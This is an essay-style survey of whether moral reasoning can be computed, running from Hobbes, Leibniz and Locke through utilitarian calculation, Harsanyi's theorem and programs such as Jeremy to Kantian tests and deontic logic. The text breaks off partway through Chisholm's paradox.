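# Is ethics computable? Moral reasoning as computation, and whether machines could reason about morality better than people

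## What it would mean for ethics to be computable

Ethics is computable if a fixed set of explicit steps could turn a description of any situation into the right answer about what to do. The idea dates back at least to the seventeenth century, when Thomas Hobbes described reasoning as a kind of arithmetic and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped to settle moral disputes by written calculation. Modern work on the question combines moral philosophy with the mathematical theory of what computers can do and, more recently, with experiments on AI systems.

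Suppose someone has falsely accused your friend, and you could save the friend's life by lying. Lanzarone and Gobbo (2008), in *Is Computer Ethics Computable?*, wrote a short program that judges whether conduct is wrong in cases like this. The programmer describes what people did, such as an agent lying in reaction to an accusation, and supplies moral premises: damage is bad, lying causes damage, and saving a friend's life is an acceptable motive for someone who reacts to a false accusation. The program marks conduct as wrong if it causes something bad, unless the agent had an acceptable motive and did not react out of proportion. It then lists the wrongdoers. The list includes an agent who lies in reaction to a valid accusation, but not the agent who lies for the falsely accused friend. If the programmer adds one line making a friend's life an acceptable motive when the accusation is valid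 too, the program no longer lists either agent.

The deduction is trivial. Lanzarone and Gobbo supplied the moral premise that a friend's life excuses a lie, and the program did nothing to establish it. A procedure for the friend's case therefore needs all the morally relevant facts, along with either a set of moral premises or a way to arrive at them. It could return a verdict alone (permitted, forbidden or required), a ranking of the options, or a verdict with reasons. Lanzarone and Gobbo conclude provisionally, from examples rather than a proof, that ethics hardly seems computable in general but that part of it may be.

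A *decision procedure* is a finite set of explicit steps that takes any question of a given kind and returns an answer. Long division is one example. A procedure always exists for a single yes-or-no question, because either "print yes" or "print no" is the right program, but this is useless when nobody knows which. The same holds for any finite list of cases, since a table of answers could cover them all. People who ask whether ethics is computable want to know whether one procedure could handle an open-ended range of cases, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

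A class of questions is *computable* if a Turing machine could carry out a decision procedure for it. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. Most computer scientists accept Church's thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that an explicit step-by-step method can.

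A computable question can still take too long to answer. A problem is *tractable* if the time and memory needed to solve it grow no faster than a polynomial (such as the square or the cube) in the size of the problem. Imagine an official who must choose which of 60 requests for help to grant, where the merit of granting one depends on which others she grants. Looking at every pair of requests takes about 60², or 3,600, steps, which a computer running a billion steps a second finishes in microseconds. Trying every combination takes 2⁶⁰ steps, more than a billion billion, and would take the same computer about 37 years. With ten more requests, it would take more than 37,000 years. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, criticizes debates about moral machines for mostly measuring AI against human capacities, and starts instead from what computational systems can and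 cannot do. Brains have limited time and memory too, so people also face this problem.

### Three questions that people run together

"Is ethics computable?" can mean any of the following:

1. Does some computable function take described cases to correct verdicts?
2. Is human moral reasoning itself a computation?
3. Could a machine's moral judgements be better than ours?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose that a computable function from cases to correct verdicts exists. A program that computed it would not show that people reach their own moral verdicts by computing, just as a program that predicts the tides does not show that the sea does arithmetic. People might also never find such a program, or it might take centuries to run, so the machines they actually build could still judge worse than they do.

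Many people who think of the brain as a physical information-processing system expect human moral reasoning to be a computation. If they are right, a machine could in principle copy it. But people may be computing the wrong thing, just as a child who always forgets to carry the one follows a definite procedure for addition and gets wrong sums. A machine that copied human moral reasoning would copy such mistakes too, so it would not reason better than people do.

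A machine could also do better than people on problems that no procedure solves in every case. The philosopher James Moor uses the halting problem as an example in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). The problem is to determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. No Turing machine can do this and, as far as anyone knows, people cannot do it infallibly either. Moor expects that computers would still do it better than people for sufficiently complex programs. If moral questions were like that, ethics would be uncomputable, but machines might still answer them better than people.

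Whether a machine's moral verdicts are correct, or better than a person's, depends on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. Frank and Klincewicz argue in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* that until engineers take a view on these questions, it is unclear what building an AI that makes moral judgements amounts to. If moral claims report facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, a correct verdict is one that matches the facts. If they express the commitments of a person or a community, there may be a different function for each person or community, and someone has to decide which one the machine should compute. A reader commenting on *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*, an essay that treats morality as a kind of computation, asked what determines which computation a given person is referring to, and worried that the answer would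 be badly underdetermined. One person's moral judgements so far might fit many functions that disagree about the next case.

Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that the whole project of building ethics into machines presupposes a flawed understanding of what ethics is. If he is right, it is a mistake to look for a function from cases to verdicts at all. This is a more basic objection than saying that the function exists but no machine can compute it.

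### The rationalist hope

The hope that such a function exists owes much to *moral rationalism*, the view that reason alone can discover moral truths or ground moral requirements. Hobbes did not quite hold this view, but he contributed the idea that reasoning is a kind of arithmetic. In *Of Reason and Science*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he defined reason as "reckoning", the adding and subtracting of the consequences of names. Logicians add two names to make an affirmation, two affirmations to make a syllogism, and many syllogisms to make a demonstration. Writers on politics add together "pactions", or agreements, to find people's duties, and lawyers add laws to facts to find the right and wrong in private people's actions. This reasoning therefore starts from agreements and laws that people have already made, much as Lanzarone and Gobbo's program starts from moral premises supplied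 by its programmers.

Hobbes also acknowledged that treating reasoning as arithmetic does not settle every disagreement. Even the ablest reasoners sometimes get sums wrong, and a sum does not become right because many people approve it. Two parties who disagree about a calculation must therefore choose an arbitrator and accept his decision, or else come to blows.

Leibniz thought he could replace the arbitrator with a test. In *The True Method*, an essay of about 1677, he asked why proof had succeeded in mathematics and almost nowhere else. He answered that mathematicians can check a result easily because they test symbols on paper instead of the things themselves. For example, one can check that 1,677 times 365 is 612,105 without counting any objects, by casting out nines, which means adding the digits of each number until a single digit remains. 1,677 gives 3 and 365 gives 5. Their product,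 15, gives 6, and so does 612,105. A mismatch would expose an error, though a match does not rule one out. Morality, law and medicine had no such test, so able people made mistakes without noticing, or reached the truth and could not persuade anyone.

Leibniz proposed a language whose symbols would express every thought as exactly as numerals express numbers. Reasoning on any subject would become calculation, and he would answer anyone who doubted a conclusion with "Let us calculate, sir." He always added that the calculation yields only what follows from the information given. Where the facts are too few for certainty, it would still show which conclusion is most probable, and he thought reason could do no more than that. The method would let people agree on what follows from shared premises, but it does little to explain how people who disagree over moral premises would come to share them.

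In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke placed morality among the sciences "capable of demonstration", with proofs as incontestable as those of mathematics. His best-known example is the proposition that where there is no property there is no injustice. Property is a right to something, and injustice is the violation of that right, so the proposition follows as surely as the theorem that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles. Philosophy Pages' *A Guide to Locke's Essay* explains that Locke was confident because ideas of actions and moral rules are not copied from anything in nature, so the mind can grasp them completely and see how they are related.

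Locke thought that morality lagged behind geometry for two reasons. A drawn triangle stays the same while someone studies it, but a moral word can change meaning between speakers or even within one person's argument. Moral ideas also have so many parts that people lose track of some during a long deduction. He thought strict definitions would help with the changing meanings, and he hoped that algebra or something like it might one day solve the remaining difficulties.

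The example shows how little a definition can prove, though. It establishes that injustice requires property, but not who owns what or whether the owner may refuse a starving stranger. In *Locke on Morality* (2011), an imagined conversation between Locke and the student of language Terence Moore, Moore points out that Locke's own arguments about language count against the view that morality can be demonstrated in any strong sense. Locke's friend William Molyneux pressed him for a treatise on morality in 1693, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Moral Philosophy*, the promised science appears neither in the *Essay* nor in any later work.

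Immanuel Kant, a century on, made reason the source of duty itself. He held that moral requirements bind every rational being, whatever that being happens to want, and that reason can test the principles people act on. In an essay of 1797 he applied this to a case very close to the friend's, and concluded that lying is wrong even to save a friend from a possible murderer. Benjamin Constant, whom he was answering, thought that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible. So two people who both appealed to reason got opposite outputs from the same input, and no test like casting out nines was available to find the error. (David Hume's objection that reason sets no ends would explain the deadlock.)

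### Judging a computer's decisions

Moor asked how anyone would find out whether a computer decides well, rather than whether moral truths are provable.

Moor distinguishes two senses of deciding. In the narrow sense, to decide is to select a course of action, as when someone picks a card in a card trick. In the broad sense, it includes investigating the options, evaluating them, and choosing on that basis. A coin toss can decide a matter only in the narrow sense, and an obvious objection is that a computer is an elaborate coin. Moor answers with Arthur Samuel's checkers program. The program could not search the whole game, which Samuel estimated to involve some 10⁴⁰ choices of moves. Instead, it looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted the formula's weights over many games, some of them against itself. It began as a poor player and eventually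 beat a human champion. Moor considers this a clear case of deciding in the broad sense. He does not think the lack of consciousness matters, since people make many decisions, such as those in heavy traffic, without being aware of making them.

Moor says the quality of such decisions is essentially an empirical matter, because one can gather evidence about how well a computer does a given intellectual task. For most tasks in 1979, nobody knew whether computers would ever match people. Moor thought that neither enthusiasts nor sceptics had the evidence for their predictions. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had announced in 1958 that machines would cover the whole range of human problems in the "visible future", while Hubert Dreyfus judged further significant progress extremely unlikely. The program DENDRAL could match the best chemists at identifying the structure of certain families of molecules,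 but over most of chemistry computers were at the level of a novice or worse.

The right kind of evidence depends on the standards that apply to the decision. Under *clear standards*, every decision is plainly correct or incorrect. Someone who bets on horses either picks winners or doesn't, and if the record is good, hardly anyone will care about the explanations. Under *fuzzy standards*, at least some decisions are hard to classify as correct or incorrect. A professor's grades are like this, so the way to judge the professor is by the justifications for individual grades. Moor's computer example is MYCIN, which advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It had more than 200 rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", and it could display the rules behind a recommendation. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommended treatments acceptable in 75% of cases,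 although the experts sometimes disagreed about what was correct.

Most contested moral questions fall on the fuzzy side, so on this scheme a moral machine's reputation would have to depend largely on its justifications. That seems right, but it relies on a feature of MYCIN that other systems may lack. The rules that MYCIN cited were the rules that had produced its advice. If a system reaches a verdict in one way and composes its justification in another, the quality of the justification is much weaker evidence about the verdict. The people who assess the justification also have to use their own moral standards, and where they disagree about those, they may disagree about the machine's competence too.

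Moor argues that computers could be competent decision makers, against the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who held that they should never act as judges or psychiatrists because they would always reach their decisions on bases that no human being should accept. Moor replies that an informed outsider can be competent, as a foreign doctor may be, and that a computer might conceivably support its rulings with detailed precedents or even a superb theory of justice. He also warns against credulity. A company might announce that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff when the computer only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority. Moor thinks we should always ask what exactly the computer is competent at and how anyone has shown it.

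Moor distinguishes the ability to decide from the power to decide, which depends on position and authority. Many people could make presidential decisions, for example, but only one person at a time has the power to. A computer's competence therefore does not settle what it should be allowed to do. Moor rejects three general rules, which would bar computers from making decisions that people want to make themselves, that people make more competently, or that people cannot override. He argues that breaking each rule would serve human values better in some circumstances. His example against the third rule is an imagined case in which computer-driven cars save many lives until passengers start overriding them.

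He keeps one prohibition, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be or how to rank them. He argues that we ultimately judge everything else by these goals and values, so by definition there are no further goals by which to evaluate a change in them, and that people want computers to work for human ends. He adds that we lose little by this ban, because people rarely change their basic values.

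The ban concerns authority, so it would stand even if the machine turned out to be the better judge. But its clause about priorities probably rules out much more than Moor acknowledges. Whether to lie for the falsely accused friend is a question about how honesty ranks against a life. Even a program that recommends a drug has to weigh the chance of a cure against the risk of harm to the patient. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Deborah Johnson (2025) argues along these lines that the ban is impossible to keep, because values are intertwined with computer decision making. Moor could answer that people should set the ranking and let the computer apply it. That would work if people had a ranking complete enough to apply to new cases, but the argument between Kant and Constant suggests that they do not have one even for a lie that saves a life.

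## Adding up consequences

If people have no ranking of values that covers every new case, one remedy is to measure everything by a single value. Utilitarians hold that only well-being matters in itself, and that the right act is the one that produces the largest total of it. Honesty, promises and laws count only through their effects on that total. In *hedonistic act utilitarianism*, the classical version, well-being is pleasure minus pain, and the calculation applies to each act separately. As a procedure, it goes like this:

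1. List the acts open to you, including doing nothing.
2. For each act, predict the possible outcomes and how probable each one is.
3. For each outcome, give every affected person a number for their gain or loss.
4. Multiply each number by the probability of the outcome.
5. Add up the results for each act.
6. Choose the act with the largest total. If there is a tie, any of the best acts will do.

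Suppose a council is deciding whether to run a night bus. Ana, a nurse who finishes work at two in the morning, would gain 6 from it. Ben, a light sleeper who lives above the stop, would lose 4. The total is +2, which is higher than the 0 for doing nothing, so the council should run the bus. If there is only a 50% chance that Ana will stay on night shifts, her expected gain falls to 3, the total is −1, and the council should not run it.

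Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, recommends consequentialist theories for machines because they are algorithmic and always return an answer, whereas duties can conflict. One objection is that predicting all the consequences would require near-omniscience. He replies that people are even further from omniscience, and that a machine could use rules of thumb, such as looking mainly at local effects. The amount of computation that prediction requires is a serious problem in its own right. Even with perfect predictions, the procedure needs the numbers in step 3, and it is much less clear where those come from.

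### Formulas for virtue and pleasure

The Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson, in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), held that the best action produces "the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers". In the subtitle of the first edition, he promised an attempt at "a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson*. His main formula is M = B × A, where M is the quantity of public good that an agent produces, B is the agent's benevolence and A is the agent's ability, so B = M/A. A rich man with an ability of 100 who does 10 units of good has a benevolence of 0.1, while a poor man with an ability of 5 who does 4 units has a benevolence of 0.8. Virtue is perfect when M = A, because the agent is then doing all the good he can.

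Hutcheson corrected for self-interest (I). If the agent expected to profit from the act, some of the good was due to self-love, so B = (M − I)/A. If the act went against the agent's interest, his benevolence had to overcome that interest, so B = (M + I)/A.

These formulas grade the agent from results that someone has already measured, and they don't help anyone choose between acts. Hutcheson gave no unit for M or A. He also allowed the "Dignity, or moral Importance" of the people affected to make up for their small number, which adds another quantity that nobody knows how to measure. He dropped the formulas from the final edition.

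Jeremy Bentham applied the arithmetic to acts in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He listed seven circumstances that determine the value of a pleasure or pain: intensity, duration, certainty, propinquity (how soon it will come), fecundity (the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow), purity (the chance that sensations of the opposite kind won't follow) and extent (how many people it affects). To judge an act, Bentham weighs each affected person's pleasures against their pains, then combines the balances.

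A clock can measure duration and propinquity, and counting those affected gives the extent, once someone has decided whom to include. Certainty, fecundity and purity are probabilities, so records of similar cases can supply estimates. Intensity is much harder to measure because it has no agreed unit, yet the total depends on it, since nobody can add an hour of pain to the sum without knowing how bad the pain is. The sum is also the same whatever order the pleasures come in, although most people would enjoy a meal less if dessert came first. Bentham's followers answered that the order changes the intensity of each pleasure, which makes the total depend even more on the quantity they could not measure.

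### Numbers from gambles

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get numbers from a person's choices between gambles, without measuring any feelings. Call a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability, a *prospect*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out four axioms for ranking prospects, which can be put in terms of any three prospects X, Y and Z:

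- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, it stays better when the same chance of getting Z instead is mixed into both.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another such gamble is worse than Y.

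Anyone whose ranking satisfies these axioms ranks prospects by *expected utility*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose Ben likes having no bus best and a bus all night least, and we assign these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0. He can choose between a bus that stops at midnight and a gamble with some chance of no bus and otherwise a bus all night. If he is indifferent when the chance of no bus is 70%, the midnight bus has a utility of 0.7 for him. The same method gives a number to everything he ranks, and the choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints is arbitrary.

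The axioms look like requirements of consistency. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea would pay a little for each of three swaps and end up with the drink he started with. Completeness is more doubtful in ethics, because some options, such as betraying a friend and breaking a just law, may be incomparable. But many economists and philosophers accept all four axioms as conditions of rational choice. The economist John Harsanyi showed that people who accept them and one modest moral principle must also accept adding up consequences.

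### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 has three premises. Each individual's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms. So does the moral ranking of a social observer, someone who judges what is better overall. And the observer respects unanimity: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

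W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took for granted that wellbeing should be summed. They call Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism a strong candidate for the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory.

A simplified version of their proof shows why the utilities add. Ana wants a ride home, Ben wants a quiet night, and the council could satisfy both of them, either one, or neither. The observer's utility is set to 0 if neither gets their wish. Suppose the council chooses between two coin tosses. On the first, both get their wish if the coin lands heads, and neither does if it lands tails. On the second, only Ana gets her wish on heads, and only Ben gets his on tails. Each person has a 50% chance of getting their wish on either toss, so the tosses are equally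 good for each of them, and the observer must rate them as equal. By the expected-utility rule, half the observer's utility from satisfying both must then equal half the utility from satisfying only Ana plus half the utility from satisfying only Ben. The utility of satisfying both is therefore the sum of the utilities of satisfying each alone. When only Ana's outcome varies, the observer has to rank prospects as she does, so the observer's utility changes in proportion to hers, and that proportion is her weight in the sum.

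Anyone who cares about equality will hesitate over the two tosses, because the first always leaves Ana and Ben equally well off, while the second always leaves one with everything and the other with nothing. An observer who respects unanimity can't take that difference into account. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention critics who accept the unanimity principle for certain outcomes but not for risky ones, and others who reject independence.

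The forum essay *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* defends the opposite view. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to give an AI the goals that people would have if they knew more and thought better.) The essay says that the axioms are so elementary that an intuition in favour of equality should give way to them, and that a good way to distribute goods need not be a good way to distribute utility. The second point is right, and Hutcheson had already noticed something similar. A gift from a rich person to a poor one usually adds more happiness than it removes, so a utilitarian has a reason to spread goods evenly without valuing equality for its own sake. The first point is much less convincing, because the unanimity principle, applied to gambles, already assumes that only each individual's prospects matter, which egalitarians deny.

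### Whose scale?

The theorem does not determine the weights. When Ana gained 6 from the bus and Ben lost 4, the total was +2 and the bus beat doing nothing. If we double every number on Ben's scale, his −4 becomes −8, the total becomes −2, and doing nothing beats the bus. Yet Ben still has the same preferences, accepts the same gambles and satisfies the same axioms. The axioms fix his scale only up to a choice of zero and unit, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Choosing his unit therefore means choosing how much he counts against Ana in the sum.

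Choosing the unit on principle requires *interpersonal comparisons of utility*, judgements about whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how impartiality would help if people can compare levels of well-being. An impartial observer is indifferent between two outcomes that differ only in who has which level. Together with the theorem, this indifference implies that a single utility function can be used for everyone. But we would first have to know when Ana and Ben are equally well off, and neither person's choices between gambles can show that.

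In another argument, first published in 1953, Harsanyi imagined an observer with an equal chance of taking the place of anyone affected, including their tastes and other traits. A rational observer in this position would also choose the option with the largest sum of utilities. However, to calculate that sum, she would first have to decide whether getting a ride as Ana is worth more than getting a quiet night as Ben.

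Harsanyi thought that moral agents must act as if they made such comparisons even when the facts don't settle them, just as rational people act as if they assigned probabilities to hypotheses. He may well be right, but two observers who both satisfy the axioms could act as if they had made opposite comparisons, so the council still wouldn't know whether to run the bus.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that most other ways to put numbers on well-being build in a substantial assumption. Health economists sometimes use the time trade-off, in which a state of health gets the value 1/4 if four years in it are as good as one year in a good state. This assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years, so it rules out diminishing returns to longevity. In the person trade-off, a state gets 1/4 if bringing four people up to it from a neutral state is as good as bringing one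 person up to the good state. This assumes that moral value is a sum, so using it to argue for that view would be circular. Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1881 counting the smallest increases in pleasure that a person can notice. On that measure, a more sensitive person gets more well-being from the same pay rise, so the procedure would tend to direct money to the most sensitive people.

### Do these utilities measure welfare?

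The economist Amartya Sen raised another objection, which would hold even if the weights were settled. Harsanyi's utilities represent rankings of gambles, and Sen saw no reason to think they measure how well off people are. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) quote his 1986 complaint that the theorem has "no independent concept of individual utilities" to add up, and so is a much weaker claim than classical utilitarianism. John Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, explains that he and Sen took von Neumann–Morgenstern utility to be ordinal, meaning it only ranks prospects from worse to better. A utilitarian sum requires cardinal utility, in which the sizes of the differences between utilities are also meaningful.

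Suppose we could measure well-being directly, and everyone's utility were the square root of their well-being. In one outcome, Ana and Ben each have 5 units of well-being, and in another, Ana has 10 and Ben has none. Total well-being is the same, but the utilities add up to about 4.5 in the first outcome and about 3.2 in the second, so the observer prefers the first. She satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises, yet she is a *prioritarian*, someone who gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off, rather than a utilitarian.

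Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that the theorem does not establish utilitarianism by itself, but they think it is important because it ties attitudes to inequality to attitudes to risk. The square root that makes the observer favour the worse off also makes it better for each person not to gamble with their own well-being. To get utilitarianism, we have to add the assumption that a prospect is exactly as good for a person as their expected well-being from it. Then a bet with equal chances of doubling your well-being and reducing it to zero would be just as good for you as keeping what you have, which is hard to believe. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend this assumption indirectly. They argue that Harsanyi's premises and impartiality together require the same attitude to risk for everyone, and that neutrality seems privileged because it is symmetrical. This argument seems weak, since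 a mild caution shared by everyone would meet the requirement equally well.

Greaves (2017) gives a better reply in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*. She argues that "well-being" never had a precise quantitative meaning that Harsanyi's utilities could fail to match. In her analogy, people in a warehouse can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which one fits through the door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the side length, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. If amounts of well-being are vague in the same way, utilitarians may adopt expected utility as their measure. The sum of utilities is then the sum of well-being, which answers Sen's objection. But this doesn't help the council much, because someone still has to compare Ana with Ben.

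Harsanyi's theorem takes everyone's utilities as given, so the weights might depend on them, and a change in Ben's tastes could alter how much he counts. Philippe Mongin (1994) answered this worry by proving a version in which one rule has to cover all the utilities people might have. He argued that this version meets at least one of Sen's major objections, though he left several questions of interpretation open. Fleurbaey and Mongin later started from an observer who already adds up utilities in the classical sense when outcomes are certain. They think we need an independent benchmark of this kind to tell whether the theorem has anything to do with utilitarianism.

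### A program called Jeremy

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe Jeremy, a program that avoids these problems by leaving the estimates to its user. They began with hedonistic act utilitarianism because it is the one theory that clearly tries to make ethics computable. The user describes each act and names the people it affects. For each person, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three levels of likelihood. Jeremy converts the levels of pleasure to 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results for each act, and displays the act or acts with the highest total.

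In the case of the falsely accused friend, a user might enter that lying is very likely to be very pleasurable for the friend (2 × 0.8 = 1.6) and somewhat likely to be somewhat displeasurable for the accuser (−1 × 0.5 = −0.5). Lying then scores 1.1. If telling the truth has the opposite effects, it scores −1.1, so Jeremy recommends lying.

The five labels determine how one person's pleasure or displeasure is weighed against another's. "Very displeasurable" is worth −2 for everyone, the lowest value on the scale, so a very likely death scores at worst −1.6. Two people who are very likely to be somewhat pleased by the death score 0.8 each, which cancels it exactly. With a third such person, Jeremy would recommend the killing over doing nothing. A finer scale would avoid this result, and another version of the algorithm also multiplies by the duration of the pleasure. But somebody would still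 have to decide how many mild pleasures outweigh a death, if any number does.

Anderson and colleagues thought an ideal version of Jeremy could have advantages over a person, because it would do the arithmetic strictly, treat everyone impartially and consider all the possible acts. They concluded that machines could follow the theory at least as well as people, given the same data. This is plausible, but they gave up on the theory itself. They wanted an ethical theory to be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists, and they judged that this one fails the last requirement. For example, it can permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Mill's attempt to show that justice is part of utility did not persuade them. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), Anderson and Anderson added that what people deserve depends on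 what they have done, whereas the theory considers only future consequences. They moved on to theories with several duties, and to having a computer learn from cases how to resolve conflicts between those duties.

### What a machine would have to estimate

A machine that worked without a user would have to make the estimates itself. The statistician I. J. Good (1986), in *Ethical machines*, thought an ultra-intelligent machine might adopt the principle of maximizing expected utility. To apply it, the machine would have to estimate how one person's utility compares with another's, how much weight to give future generations, and what moral value to assign to non-human organisms. Good suggested that the machine could derive ethical principles by analysing human behaviour and moral writing, and he did not think people had to solve all these philosophical problems first.

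Better measurement would help with some of this, such as how much pain a fish can feel. But some of what Good calls estimates are choices about the formula. Suppose one policy leads to a future with 10 people at a well-being of 10, and another to a future with 30 people at 4. The second has the larger total, 120 against 100, and the first has the higher average. A machine could get all four numbers right and still have no basis for choosing between the policies. In *Which consequentialism*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) discuss numerous "free variables" in consequentialist theories, on which people's intuitions conflict. Different settings of these variables define different procedures, and someone has to choose the settings before a machine can compute an answer.

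### One passenger against five

Della Foresta describes a case in which adding up the consequences gives a clear answer. Two self-driving cars are travelling side by side on a crowded motorway, one with five passengers and the other with one. Another vehicle careens towards the car with five. The two cars can communicate, and if the car with one passenger drives itself off the road, the other can take its lane and escape. He concludes that the car with one passenger is obliged to sacrifice that passenger.

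Many people would say that this violates the passenger's rights. John Rawls made a more general complaint in 1971, that utilitarianism does not take the distinction between persons seriously. Adding up gains and losses makes sense within one life. A patient may accept a painful operation in exchange for years of good health, because she is the one who gets those years. But the passenger who dies gets nothing in return, and the six passengers do not form a larger person who comes out ahead.

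Utilitarians can answer that rights are useful. Hutcheson noted that laws often prohibit a whole class of actions, even though some of them would do good, because people would make too many mistakes if they were allowed to judge each case. Only a being that never made such mistakes, like the archangel Hare imagined, could safely calculate every time. The same reasoning might protect the lone passenger, if people refused to travel in cars that were ready to sacrifice them. Rosenqvist (2020), in *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, partly defends the theory against objections that it fails to guide action and that it conflicts with moral intuitions. A right defended by its usefulness, however, lapses whenever violating it would do more good and nobody would find out.

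Harsanyi's work suggests a deeper reply. Suppose the six passengers have to agree on a rule before they know which seats they will get. If the cars save the larger group, each passenger has a five-in-six chance of survival, and if the second car protects its occupant, each has only a one-in-six chance. All six would choose to save the larger group, so the rule does not sacrifice anyone's prospects to anyone else's. This is a strong argument where people face the same risks. But someone who always travels alone will never be one of the five, so the rule can only make her prospects worse, and she has no self-interested reason to agree to it. To justify the rule to her, a utilitarian has to say either that her loss is smaller than the other travellers' gains or that she should choose as if she might have been one of them, and she can reject both for the reason Rawls gave.

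## Deriving duties by logic

Kant's test for a moral duty doesn't add anything up, so nobody has to weigh Ana's gain from the night bus against Ben's loss. It applies to the principle behind an act, which Kant called a *maxim*. A maxim states what the agent will do, in what circumstances and for what purpose. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant held that you should act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law. As a procedure, the test goes like this:

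1. State the maxim of the act you are considering.
2. Imagine a world in which everyone with the same purpose, in the same circumstances, acts on it.
3. Check whether you could act on the maxim in that world without contradiction. If not, there is a *contradiction in conception*, and you must never act on the maxim.
4. If you could, check whether willing that world contradicts something that every rational agent must will. If it does, there is a *contradiction in the will*, and you have a looser duty to act otherwise at least some of the time.
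5. If you find neither contradiction, the maxim is permissible.

Kant's standard example is the lying promise. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) uses a version in which Karli needs money to travel and considers promising to repay her friend Jan, with no intention of doing so. Her maxim fails at step 3 because if everyone who needed money made false promises to get it, nobody would believe them, and Karli could not get money that way.

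A maxim of never helping anyone, in order to have more free time, reaches step 4 because a world in which nobody helps anybody is coherent. But Karli needed care as an infant and will need doctors when she is ill, so if she wills that world, she rejects help she needs in order to will anything at all. She therefore has to help some people sometimes, though the test doesn't settle whom or how much. Whether Karli would like the imagined world doesn't matter in either case, which makes Kant's test different from the Golden Rule.

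### What kind of contradiction?

People can imagine a world full of liars without contradicting themselves, so the test needs a more exact account of where the contradiction lies. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished three readings in 1985:

- On the *logical* reading, the act becomes impossible. If everyone made false promises, the practice of promising would not exist, so Karli could not make a promise of any kind.
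- On the *teleological* reading, the universal practice conflicts with a natural purpose. Promising serves to let people rely on each other's word, and universal lying would defeat that purpose.
- On the *practical* reading, which Korsgaard prefers, the act stops achieving the agent's own purpose. Jan would not believe Karli, so the promise would not get her the money.

The lying promise is wrong on all three readings, but they give different results for acts that don't depend on a convention. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, discusses a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. Killing would still be possible if every mother did this, so the logical reading doesn't rule it out. The teleological reading can rule it out only after someone has decided what people's natural purposes are. The practical reading rules it out because the mother wants to be alive to enjoy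 her sleep, and she could not count on that in a world where her own mother might have killed her as a baby.

This verdict is right, but the reason for it hardly is, because making sleep less secure is not the main thing wrong with killing children. The practical reading also depends heavily on the killer's purpose. Someone who kills an enemy simply to have him dead would often succeed even if everyone with an enemy did the same. Singh and Olson nevertheless both adopt this reading because it covers many violent acts that the logical reading misses. It also gives a program the definite task of checking whether the means would still work if everyone used them.

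### A logic of obligation

To derive duties mechanically, a programmer needs a logic that can express "ought". *Deontic logic* adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that O(p) means that p ought to be the case. An act is permissible if it isn't true that one ought not to do it. Ernst Mally attempted such a logic in the 1920s, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, the subject became a full discipline in the 1950s. The standard system has two important rules:

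- If O(p → q) and O(p), then O(q). (The arrow means "if … then".)
- O(p) and O(¬p) are never both true. (The sign ¬ means "not".)

In 1963, Roderick Chisholm described an ordinary situation that this system cannot handle. Let h mean that Jones goes to help his neighbours, and let t mean that he tells them he is coming.

1. Jones ought to go: O(h).
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: O(h → t).
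3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them: ¬h → O(¬t).
4. He doesn't go: ¬h.

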